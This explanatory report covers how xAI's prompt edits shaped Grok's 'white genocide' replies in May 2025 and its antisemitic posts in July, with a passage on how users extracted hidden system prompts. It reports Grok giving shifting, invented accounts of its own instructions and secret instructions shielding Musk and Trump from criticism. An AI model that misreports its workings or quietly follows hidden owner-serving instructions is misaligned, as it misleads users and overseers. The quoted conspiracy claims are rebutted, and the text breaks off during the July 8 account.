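# Grok's extremist outputs of May and July 2025 and the instruction edits behind them

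## How Grok's replies on X were produced and steered before May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX under a new name. xAI released Grok in November 2023 and later connected it to X, the social network that Musk also owns. Its posts there caused an outcry twice in 2025. In May, it inserted false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and other unrelated topics. In July, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed both episodes to changes in the bot's written instructions, not to the underlying model. Judging that explanation requires knowing what such instructions do and what else goes into a reply.

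### Weights and instructions

The core of Grok is a large language model: a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates which word is likely to come next. (Strictly it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the estimate again on the longer text, until it has a whole answer. X gives much the same account on its help page for Grok. At every step the program computes

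P(next token | text so far; weights)

where the weights are the numbers inside the program that fix how it gets from the text to the estimate. Grok-1, the first version, had 314 billion of them, according to Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, a study of how people use the bot on X. A developer who wants different answers can mostly do one of two things, change the weights or change the text.

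Developers change a model's weights by training it. xAI (2025) described the first and largest round of training in a consumer FAQ dated May 12. The model processes a huge body of text from the internet, and its weights shift as it learns associations between words. Afterward, it no longer has access to the documents. Next comes post-training, which uses a much smaller set of material that the developer chooses to shape the model's behavior. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, Mark Riedl, who directs Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, described two common forms. In fine-tuning, programmers write new sample outputs and train the model on them. In reinforcement learning, they give outputs numerical scores, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

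Changing the text is far simpler. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions in plain language, and the software puts it in front of the user's message on every request, because the model keeps no memory of it between requests. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, warned in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models do not precisely understand these prompts and are still doing "the statistical trick of predicting the next word". That description of the mechanism is right, but the instructions can still strongly affect the output. For example, post-training makes a brief answer the likely continuation when the prompt demands brevity.

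Suppose a reply bot runs on one instruction, "Answer the user's question briefly." It gives short answers to one person who asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is and another who asks who won last night's baseball game. Someone at the company then adds a second sentence, "Mention that tea is good for you." From the next request onward, that sentence is part of the text from which the model computes every answer, whatever the question. If ten thousand people use the bot in the following hour, many of them will get answers that mention tea. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting the sentence restores the earlier behavior from the next answer onward.

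To get the tea into the weights, the company would have to assemble a large set of sample answers that mention tea, train the model on them, check that it hasn't become worse at something else, and then replace the old model with the new one. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that even correcting one false belief this way would be "pretty time-consuming and technically difficult". Guzdial also expected a careful change to the weights to show up only where it was relevant, whereas a crude addition to the prompt can show up anywhere. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it can fail because, as Riedl pointed out, fine-tuning can overshoot and make the model apply a newly learned pattern where it doesn't belong. Changes to the network can also show up everywhere by design. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic built a version of its chatbot Claude that steered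 every subject to the Golden Gate Bridge, by finding the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplifying them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* rightly calls this much more involved than editing a prompt.

Because prompt edits are so quick to make, developers use them to fix problems as they arise. Platformer recounts that Drew Breunig went through Claude's 17,000-word system prompt and found many such fixes, including one that had Claude treat Donald Trump as president although its training data stopped in October 2024. But nobody can tell from a new sentence's wording what effect it will have, so developers may discover the effect only after the public does. Riedl noted that models can react unpredictably to instructions, especially where one conflicts with another or with what the user wants. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things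 on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

### From a tag to a public reply

On March 7, 2025, heise online reported in *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* that users could question Grok in public by tagging it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges between that day and May 28, making it the best record of the bot's behavior in the weeks around the first scandal.

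If a user on X replies to a photograph of a flooded airport with "@grok is this true?", the tag sends a request to xAI's system. The question can't be answered without the post above it, so the system sends the model the thread context (the earlier posts in the conversation) along with the instructions. This context matters a great deal for Grok because 79.8% of the prompts that Bobek and colleagues collected were replies inside an existing thread.

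Grok can search public X posts and the web, and according to X, the model itself determines whether to search. The results are added to its input as text. Grok can therefore discuss events that happened after its training ended, such as a flood that morning, but its answers can also repeat what X users have just posted, whether or not it is true. Posts can also influence Grok more slowly through training, since X may share public posts with xAI for that purpose.

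The system then inserts the user's question and a "post analysis" into a template. xAI published this template in mid-May 2025, and Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces it. The template opens by stating that Grok is replying to a query on X and should be "balanced and neutral". The question and the analysis come next, followed by ten instructions. Most of these concern format, such as answering in the language of the question, using no more than 750 characters, and outputting only the final response. Of the two that don't, one describes Grok as "extremely skeptical" and adds, "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The other tells the model to treat the analysis as a first-pass internet search whose results "are NOT your beliefs".

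This wording dates from just after the May episode, so it doesn't show what the bot's instructions were in March or April. But the reference to a "post analysis" implies at least two passes, one that examines the post and searches, and one that writes the reply. Volcengine's copy contains four of xAI's files, and none is labeled as the instructions for the bot's first pass. A sentence added to those instructions would still affect the public reply through the analysis, but it wouldn't appear in the bot's published file.

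The model receives all of this as one long text, with labels marking which parts come from the developer and which from the user. xAI's *Chat Completions*, a documentation page for programmers, explains that these labels change how the model interprets the content. The labels affect which replies are likely but don't determine the reply. A goading post in the thread or a slanted search result is part of the same text, so it also influences the answer.

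Finally, the model continues the text and the system posts the result under the @grok name. The median wait was 2.68 minutes in the data of Bobek and colleagues. Later in 2025, Mei and colleagues found replies to only about 62% of requests. Most replies have a small audience, with a median of 44 views and no likes. But between March and September 2025, users tagged the bot in 447,083 posts asking it to check a claim, according to a working paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand described in Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* A single bad reply would usually go unnoticed, but a bad instruction applied to every reply, on a public account where anyone could take a screenshot.

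### One model, several Groks

People who compare Grok's answers are often comparing different products. In May 2025 xAI listed the Grok app and the grok.com website, Grok on X, and a service for businesses as separate offerings. On X, users can either tag Grok, which produces a public reply, or click a button on a post, which opens a chat window on their own screen.

Each product adds different text to the user's words. In Volcengine's copy, the private assistant's file is much longer than the reply bot's and contains mostly product information, such as how subscriptions and voice mode work and how to delete a stored memory. It also allows for a personality chosen by the user. It has nothing about mainstream authority or media. The button's file touches on these indirectly, with an instruction to give "truthful and based insights", where "based" is online slang for unbothered by liberal opinion.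 The same question may therefore get rather different answers from the app and the public bot, even though the weights are identical. Answers also vary by chance, because the model picks at random among likely tokens.

The API, through which programmers send requests to the model from their own software, differs more sharply. The customer writes the system prompt, and an example in xAI's developer kit runs Grok 3 with the instruction "You are a pirate assistant." The service also carries nothing over from earlier requests, so the programmer has to resend any history the model should consider. Edits to the reply bot's prompt don't affect the API. Outsiders can also use the API to test their own instructions, and The New York Times later ran tests on xAI's instructions.

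These differences can help investigators trace the source of odd output. If it appears only in the public replies, the cause is probably something specific to that bot, such as its prompt, its searches or the threads it answers in. If the same output also appears in the app and over the API with a neutral prompt, the weights may be the cause. This is only a rough test, partly because the reply bot's file names no model version, so the products may not always have run on the same weights.

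### "Truth-seeking" and the February 2025 instruction

Musk had political reasons to care about Grok's answers. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Musk accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of building "woke AI" and presented Grok, which had fewer restrictions than some rivals, as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". According to X's help page, the aim is to keep Grok "politically unbiased".

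Platformer noted that Grok's answers on immigration and transgender issues often went against Musk's views. Musk shared research that placed Grok nearer the political center than its competitors, but The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) cites earlier work in which Grok 2 leaned further left than ChatGPT. Both findings could be true if they covered different versions of Grok or different sets of questions. By the early summer of 2025, Musk was accusing Grok of "parroting legacy media".

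Grok 3 came out in mid-February 2025, and within days users were posting screenshots in which it named Trump and Musk as people who deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI who led its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". xAI's staff added an instruction to Grok's prompt that kept it from commenting on death penalty cases, and promised a permanent fix once they had found the root cause.

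A second edit came to light on February 23. According to eWeek, a user had asked Grok 3 who the biggest spreader of disinformation on X was and told it to print all the instructions it was following. Its output included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Another post, reproduced by the Latin Times, placed the line in the part of the prompt that handles search results. So the edit told the model to disregard some of what its searches found, without changing its weights or anything they encoded about either man.

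A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, because a model can easily invent a plausible prompt. Better evidence came from Babuschkin, who confirmed the line, and from TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025), which says that TechCrunch reporters reproduced the behavior once, before Trump's name returned to the answers that Sunday morning.

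Babuschkin blamed the edit on one employee, who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk "was not involved at any point". The Decoder reported that a review had also missed the edit before a larger update went live. If so, xAI had a check in place and it failed, which doesn't quite fit Babuschkin's account of someone acting alone. No outside party has confirmed who wrote the line or why, but a sentence shielding the company's owner did reach the public product and stayed there until users complained.

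Babuschkin took a more positive view, saying that "the system is working as it should". In a post that he later deleted, and that Willison (2025) preserved in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he wrote, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", explaining that users should see what xAI asks of Grok. The prompt contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident. At that point, users had to coax the text out of the chatbot, because xAI began publishing its prompts only after the May episode. The coaxing worked at least in part, since the private assistant's prompt that a user extracted and posted as phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]* opens in almost the same words as the file xAI released three weeks later.

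Grok's answer to the question about the biggest source of misinformation changed again in April. It had been naming Trump and Musk, but on April 13 The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now said the biggest source was hard to identify, even when the reporter rephrased the question. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of deliberate modification. A simultaneous shift in two models fits a change to a shared instruction better than separate training of each, though a change in search results could have had the same effect. This time, nobody produced an instruction that would explain the change.

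## May 2025: "white genocide" claims in unrelated replies

Early on Wednesday, May 14, 2025, someone edited the instructions of the @grok reply bot. For several hours that day, people who asked it about baseball, software or a kitten video got remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI later said the edit was made at about 3:15 AM "PST". This could mean 4:15 local time, since daylight time was in effect, but the Associated Press in Newsday (2025) took it as 3:15 local time.

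On Monday of that week, President Trump had announced the arrival of a first group of white Afrikaners, admitted to the United States as refugees from what he called a genocide. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted the same claim for years.

The claim is false. Genocide means acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and Czopek found no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organized killings of white farmers. In *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, Nolan and Smith (2025) cite police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the vast majority are motivated by theft. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which found that white South Africans, about 9% of the population, were underrepresented among murder victims. In 2025 a South African court called the idea of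 a white genocide "imagined", and Grok mentioned the ruling in several of its replies.

### The replies

Many of the replies addressed the user's request before turning to South Africa. When a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson, the bot answered and then went into a monologue about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media. Another user asked for an explanation of a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. The bot turned the pope's call for peace into advice about dropping your weapons and building a base with your squad, then started a new sentence with "On South Africa". TechCentral quoted a reply about why companies find it hard to switch enterprise software, which compared the task to swapping a Lego castle for wooden blocks before moving on to South Africa.

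In other replies, Grok ignored the question. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from the Westminster dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok's answer began, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial". When another user asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, Grok's answer didn't mention baseball.

Grok didn't take a consistent position on the claim. In the software reply, it described itself as "unsure" because "evidence is conflicting". In the Fortnite reply, it noted that courts dismiss the claim as a myth but added that "the truth is murky". The reply about the pitcher's pay mostly disputed the claim, citing the court ruling. At the other extreme, The Daily Beast described a reply to a user who asked where a picture was taken. Grok couldn't identify the place, but it wrote that distrust of "mainstream denials"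 was warranted and recommended "voices like Musk".

The talking points varied much less. Replies repeatedly mentioned farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers. Golbeck took this sameness as a sign that someone had "hard-coded" the response, since a chatbot's answers normally vary. The wording did vary, though, so a stock paragraph pasted into each answer is unlikely. A written instruction listing the points to cover would fit better.

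When users told Grok it was off topic, it apologized and went straight back to South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). This would be expected if the cause was in the prompt, because an apology in the thread doesn't remove the instruction. CNBC reporters got similar replies from several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025).

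By Wednesday afternoon someone had deleted most of the replies, and the behavior stopped within hours. xAI ignored reporters' questions until Thursday evening, when it posted a statement at 6:08 p.m. Pacific, almost 39 hours after the edit. That time comes from the statement's post ID, since X encodes the time of each post in its ID.

### The instruction text that Tufekci obtained

Meanwhile, a possible text of the edit had surfaced. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton sociologist and New York Times columnist, shared an exchange in which Grok printed what it labeled its "verbatim" instructions. According to the text quoted by Futurism, a technology news site, Grok was to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and regard farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant as racially motivated. It was to acknowledge that the issue was complex but "ensure this perspective is reflected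 in your responses", "even if the query is ...".

Asking a model for its prompt yields weak evidence of what the prompt contains, even though the February instruction about Musk and Trump, which users extracted in the same way, turned out to be genuine. If the prompt is in the input, the most likely output may well be a copy of it. But a model asked for instructions will usually produce text that looks like instructions, whether or not it is copying. The question can also suggest the answer, since a user who asks Grok why it keeps bringing up South Africa has already indicated what a satisfying explanation would contain.

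Grok could also pick up explanations from its searches. In one conversation that Futurism described, it cited users' posts and media reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it, which it wouldn't have needed if it were only reading its own prompt. Grok also dated the instruction to Wednesday. A prompt doesn't normally record when it was edited, so Grok probably got the date from posts or guessed it.

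Grok's explanations kept changing. On Wednesday it told CNBC that it "appears I was instructed" to address the topic, but by Thursday morning it denied that anyone had programmed it to promote harmful ideologies. When CNN asked, according to Madison365, Grok attributed the replies to its own "failure to pivot away from the incorrect topic". Another reply gave training data as the cause. After xAI published its statement, a Grok reply reproduced by VentureBeat attributed the problem to "some rogue employee", a phrase xAI hadn't used. These accounts can't all be right, and they look more like guesses adapted to each question and the day's news than the results of any inspection.

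Even so, Tufekci's text has better support than most things chatbots write about themselves. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) provides the best support, a public reply from a thread about a congressional hearing. A user had asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. Grok wrote an equivocal paragraph about Kennedy and then added, "On the South Africa topic, I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real". It then described "Kill the Boer" as "racially motivated". The user hadn't asked about instructions, and the wording is very close to Tufekci's text. Grok's replies that day also contain the elements her text calls for: farm attacks, the chant and an acknowledgment that the matter is complex.

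The order to accept the claim is therefore probably close to the real wording. The evidence for "even if the query is unrelated" is weaker. That clause is missing from both the sentence in the Kennedy reply and the explanation Grok gave Nolan and Smith, which mentioned only instructions to accept the claim and to treat the song as racially motivated. A model would also be likely to make up such a clause when a user asks why it keeps changing the subject.

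It would also help to know whether the text came from the public reply bot or a private chat, and when. xAI said that someone had changed the reply bot's prompt, so the bot would have had the real instruction in its prompt while the edit was live. In a private chat, or after the fix, Grok may have had no such instruction to copy.

### Rival explanations and xAI's statement

While xAI stayed silent, outsiders had to infer the cause from Grok's replies. The technology investor Paul Graham thought they looked like "buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch". The two computer scientists whom 404 Media interviewed suspected a hasty edit to the system prompt.

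Another possible explanation was hurried fine-tuning. Training on sample answers about South Africa could have had too strong an effect, which would explain the recurring talking points. This fits the timing less well because training is slow, although xAI could have stopped the replies quickly by restoring the old model.

Grok's repeated references to South Africa resembled the behavior of Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot with an amplified internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. In examples Platformer quoted, Golden Gate Claude recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. But Golden Gate Claude worked the bridge into the answer itself, whereas Grok typically finished one answer and then began another on South Africa. Amplifying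 a concept also doesn't give the model an instruction to cite, so it wouldn't readily explain why Grok wrote "I'm instructed".

The last possible explanation was data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the text that a model learns from or searches. Poisoned training data wouldn't produce a problem that starts and stops within a day. Poisoned search results could appear and disappear that quickly, and there were many posts about South Africa that week. But a search for how often HBO has changed its name, the subject of another off-topic reply, wouldn't normally return posts about farm attacks.

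xAI's statement on Thursday evening came down on the side of the prompt. Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt on X, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies and "core values". Whoever did it had circumvented the existing code review for prompt changes. xAI had an interest in this explanation, since the public will forgive a stray sentence more easily than a badly trained model. Still, a prompt edit accounts for the speed, the repeated talking points and the Kennedy reply, and the other theories each struggle with at least one of these.

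In its statement, xAI didn't publish the offending text, give a motive, or name the person responsible. It promised that employees would no longer be able to edit the prompt without review, which implied that an employee had made the change, but it didn't say so outright. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI also didn't disclose what had happened to those involved. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had reversed the edit, but the statement didn't include when.

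Many people suspected Musk, who kept posting about South Africa right after the incident, but no evidence has emerged that he made or ordered the edit. When a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether Musk was responsible, its reply expressed strong doubt, but the model had no access to information about who made the edit.

Later reporting has not supplied the name or the text, as far as the public record shows. The New York Times later recreated older versions of Grok by running xAI's past prompts through the API, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political*. That method can't recreate the May 14 version without its prompt, which xAI has not published.

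### Did the edit order the off-topic replies?

Because the wording is missing, it is hard to tell what kind of mistake this was. If Tufekci's text is accurate, including the last clause, Grok was following its prompt when it gave off-topic replies, and the person who wrote the prompt would have misjudged only the effect. They may have expected a slant that readers would barely notice, but Grok posted lectures on farm attacks under kitten videos, and users were mocking them within hours.

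Even on this reading, Grok followed the instruction only in part. It brought up South Africa but often didn't accept the claim as real. This isn't very surprising, since its training and its searches would both have pointed toward the courts' view, and the instruction itself called for complexity. Platformer goes too far in concluding from Grok and Golden Gate Claude that models "ultimately" express "what their creators tell them to". Grok told a good number of people that courts had rejected the conspiracy theory that someone had apparently instructed it to accept.

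Platformer also quoted the writer Max Read, who argued that the episode should make people as suspicious of "an A.I. we know how to control" as they are of a newspaper or a cable channel. That suspicion is sensible, but the May 14 replies are poor evidence that anyone at xAI knew how to control Grok.

If the instruction was narrower, and told the model to treat the claim as credible only when someone asked about South Africa, then the model extended it to subjects its author never had in mind. That would be the more worrying failure, because a colleague reviewing the instruction would have found no mention of unrelated subjects such as dog shows. Golbeck believed something close to this. She thought someone had wanted a particular answer but "made a mistake", so that the answer appeared far more often than intended.

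The main argument against this reading is that models often receive instructions that don't apply to the question, and mostly ignore them. The prompt of Grok's private assistant explains subscriptions and voice mode, but the assistant doesn't routinely bring up subscriptions when asked about unrelated subjects. Something else would probably have to be wrong for a sentence limited to South Africa to affect replies on so many other subjects.

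The sentence may have been in the wrong place. Golbeck's question and the one about the pitcher's pay both asked the bot to check something, and both answers began with "The claim of", followed by "white genocide", as though that were the claim to be checked. If someone put a sentence about South Africa where the preliminary analysis of the thread normally goes, the model could treat it as the subject of the conversation. This is speculation, but it would explain the replies that ignored the user's question, and an order to add a perspective explains them less well.

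The edit may also not have specified when it applied. An unconditional instruction to "accept the claim as real" neither requires nor forbids changing the subject, so the model would have had to infer which questions the author had in mind.

Something close to Tufekci's text seems most likely. It explains the most common pattern, an ordinary answer followed by comments on South Africa, and the Kennedy reply supports part of it. But the evidence is weakest for the clause that would show whether the off-topic replies were ordered or came from a misunderstanding. xAI could clear this up by publishing the actual sentence. Anyone with access to the same model could then run an ablation, testing the model with and without the final clause to see whether the off-topic replies stop.

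### The Holocaust reply

On Thursday, after the replies about South Africa had died down, a user asked Grok how many Jews were killed in the Holocaust. Grok attributed the figure of six million to "mainstream sources" and then wrote that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. The doubt has no basis. Abundant primary evidence, including the Nazis' own records and survivors' testimony, shows that Nazi Germany and its allies murdered six million Jews.

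The next day, Grok attributed its Holocaust answer to an "unauthorized change to my programming on May 14", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025). According to Grok's reply, the change had made it question mainstream narratives, and xAI had corrected it by May 15. The reply still included the claim that "some debate exists on exact numbers". A later article in Futurism (2025) quotes two further, contradictory replies, one describing the Holocaust answer as "nuanced, not skeptical" and the other attributing it to a "programming error".

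Many readers thought this was xAI's explanation. The headline of Kassam (2025), *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism*, attributes the explanation to the company, but the article attributes it to the chatbot. In July, members of Congress made the same mistake in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They wrote that xAI had blamed the Holocaust comment on an unauthorized modification, but the post they cited is the general statement of May 15, which doesn't mention the Holocaust. The Decoder noted that, as of May 19, xAI hadn't clarified whether the comment and the modification were connected.

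The timing makes a connection between the edit and the Holocaust reply doubtful. The letter also cites the reply, whose post number corresponds to about 7:01 a.m. Pacific on Thursday, nearly 28 hours after the edit. Nolan and Smith published their article about an hour after the reply, and Grok had already told them that the South African claim was "widely debunked". If they were asking the same bot, the edit was probably gone or nearly gone when the reply was posted. It could then have affected the reply only through earlier posts in the thread or search results that still reflected it.

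The Decoder suggested that the Holocaust reply was a side effect of the edit, because Grok had reportedly been told to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general. The two sentences that Futurism quoted from Tufekci's text contain no such order, but the prompt that xAI published on Thursday evening has a similar line, which calls Grok "extremely skeptical" and warns it against blind deference to the mainstream. If xAI merely restored the earlier version, as The Decoder reported, this line was there before the edit and remained there afterward. The Holocaust reply looks very much like a result of that line.

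On May 21, with the published prompt presumably in force, The Decoder found Grok answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources. The skeptical line could therefore have made skeptical replies about the Holocaust more likely without producing them every time. But if it contributed at all, the public was wrong to blame the Holocaust reply on a rogue employee, because xAI had approved the prompt containing the line.

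### xAI's remedies

xAI promised three changes: it would publish Grok's system prompts, tighten the review of edits and set up a team to watch the bot's answers around the clock. The first came immediately. xAI opened a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the prompts of its chat assistant and the @grok bot, and invited the public to comment on every change.

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders, but it did less to prevent another edit like the one on May 14. Someone who evades the company's review is unlikely to post the edit on GitHub, so the public copy protects users only if it updates automatically whenever the live prompt changes. It didn't update that way, and by July Willison had found that a line xAI quoted from a live prompt was missing from the published history. Prompts also don't show everything a developer can do to a bot. Igor Babuschkin, the cofounder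 who had handled the February affair, replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about xAI's other ways of steering Grok.

The monitoring team addressed a more obvious weakness. The edit went live in the middle of the night in California, and users and reporters, rather than xAI staff, drew attention to the replies. Staff on duty at that hour might have caught them much earlier. Platformer called the team a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety, "assuming xAI actually follows through".

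xAI promised only "additional checks and measures" to stop employees from bypassing the review. These might keep out an unapproved edit but would do less about an approved edit with unforeseen effects, since a reviewer who reads a sentence still has to guess what the model will do with it. xAI could find out by running the new prompt on a large number of ordinary questions before release, but its list of remedies didn't include such a test.

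## 4 to 8 July 2025: from the "politically incorrect" instruction to the "MechaHitler" posts

xAI published its next political edit to Grok's prompt on July 6, 2025. Reporters could read the new lines on GitHub by the following day, and the edit looked like the obvious cause when Grok began praising Hitler on July 8. But Grok's answers had already changed before the edit appeared there, and a few hours before the worst replies xAI made another change, which outsiders couldn't see.

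The times below are US Eastern, three hours ahead of Pacific. Several of them come from post IDs.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 17 | Musk complains that Grok is "parroting legacy media" |
| July 4, 5:23 a.m. | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| July 6, 12:42 a.m. | Grok repeats a false conspiracy theory about Jewish executives in Hollywood |
| July 6, 7:01 p.m. | xAI publishes the "politically incorrect" instruction |
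| July 8, about 2 a.m. | xAI updates code that feeds instructions to the bot |
| July 8, daytime | Grok praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler" |
| July 8, about 6 p.m. | Grok disavows its earlier posts |
| July 8, 6:13 p.m. | xAI disables the bot on X |
| July 8, 7:01 p.m. | xAI announces that it is removing "inappropriate posts" |
| July 8, night | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" instruction |

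### Musk's complaints and the July 4 announcement

In June, Musk objected to Grok telling a user that right-wing violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He called this "objectively false" and added, "Working on it" (Saeedy, 2025, *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*). Grok was right, and according to NPR the pattern goes back to at least 2001.

To fix this, Musk wanted to retrain Grok. He said Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and a new version would be trained on the result. On June 21, he also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train on. Many of the submissions were false, including claims Czopek found that secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unclear whether xAI trained Grok on any of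 this.

Early on July 4, Musk wrote that xAI had improved Grok and that users "should notice a difference". ForkLog's *Grok, “improved”, grows more politicised and contentious* (2025) notes that he gave no specifics. He could have meant new weights, a new prompt, different searches or some combination. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that he promised an upgrade "in a few days", so some of the improvement may not have been live yet.

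### The Hollywood replies came before the published edit

In the most widely shared antisemitic reply of the weekend of July 5, Grok wrote that Jewish executives dominated the major Hollywood studios and cited unnamed critics for the idea that this pushed progressive ideology into films. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the exchange. Just before noon on Saturday, July 5, a user posted that enjoying movies becomes almost impossible "once you know", without saying what. At 11:03 p.m. someone tagged Grok to ask, and it listed "anti-white stereotypes", "forced diversity" and other supposed propaganda. Another user asked whether this was true, and Grok said yes. It was then asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and injected these themes, and it answered yes again, adding the claim about Jewish executives.

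This old antisemitic conspiracy theory is false. Jewish entrepreneurs founded several of the big studios, but no Jewish group is using Hollywood to subvert its audience. The users' questions steered Grok toward the theory, and the last one practically asked who was to blame, but in the thread as thezvi quotes it, Grok was the first to mention Jews. In June, according to eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic.

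Grok posted the reply about Jewish executives at 12:42 a.m. on Sunday, July 6, 18 hours before xAI published the "politically incorrect" instruction and 49 hours before the code update. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) dates the reply to July 5, which is correct in Pacific time. *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* (Morrow and Eadicicco) lists accusations about Jews running Hollywood among the posts that began on Tuesday, July 8, though this reply came more than two days earlier.

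Grok's answers about party politics had also shifted by then. When a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, Grok answered that it would, citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It then cited Heritage again to support the view that electing more Republicans wasn't inherently bad. ForkLog links to a Bluesky post about the first answer, and the post's ID shows that it was created at 9:13 a.m. on Sunday, almost ten hours before the published edit. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the tilt to a prompt change on Monday, but that can't explain an answer that was already circulating on Sunday morning.

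Musk's July 4 improvement may have involved something other than the prompt. A user in the thread about Democrats noticed that the published prompts hadn't changed, and the exchange led to speculation that a change in retrieval was responsible. If Grok's searches had begun to favor partisan sources, its answers would have shifted without any new instruction.

Alternatively, xAI may have changed the live prompt first and published the change later. Grok's wording is weak evidence for this. In the Hollywood thread it called the supposed propaganda "substantiated by extensive critiques" and then wrote, oddly, "Critics substantiate that". The instruction that xAI published that evening allowed politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated", so the model may have been repeating a word already in its input. Two uses of one word don't prove this, but the public copy of the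 prompt didn't update automatically, so a delay of a day would be unsurprising. In that case, 7:01 p.m. was only the time of publication, and the instruction could have contributed to the Hollywood replies.

### What xAI published on July 6

The new prompt told Grok to find "diverse sources representing all parties" when answering questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics. It told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", without repeating this to the user. Grok's answers should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated. The prompt also told Grok never to mention these instructions unless someone asked directly.

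Saeedy describes the prompt as "totally rewritten". The edit also removed lines about being cautious with X posts and web search results, according to Wyatt Walls, an observer quoted by thezvi. One of these may have been the May version's warning that preliminary search results "are NOT your beliefs".

Requiring substantiation is a reasonable safeguard in principle, and it should rule out a claim that Jewish executives control culture, because the evidence for that claim is worthless. But the prompt left the model to judge what counts as substantiation, and the other changes made that judgment harder. Discounting the media weakens one source of contrary evidence, and dropping the warnings makes posts on X more persuasive. The answer about Democrats shows how little could pass for support, since it relied on a single think tank's analyses.

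Grok didn't become reliably right-wing, however. On Saturday it had partly blamed Musk and Trump for deaths in that weekend's Texas floods, arguing that their cuts to the weather services had delayed warnings. It defended this with "Facts over feelings". Like its replies about Democrats and Hollywood, this one confidently presented a contested or false claim as settled. thezvi considered this overconfidence a serious mistake in its own right, because Grok seemed to write with authority whenever it had found a source.

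### What Grok posted on July 8, and what users had asked

At about 11 p.m. Pacific on Monday, July 7, xAI updated code upstream of the reply bot. The company later said that the update had added outdated instructions to the bot's input and was active for 16 hours, and that staff noticed bad replies on Tuesday morning. *groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces the statement.

Press reports date the praise of Hitler to those 16 hours. By then, the "politically incorrect" line had been public for 31 hours without a reported case, which suggests that the line alone wasn't enough to cause it. But a provocation and a crowd of users also appeared on Tuesday, and either could have contributed.

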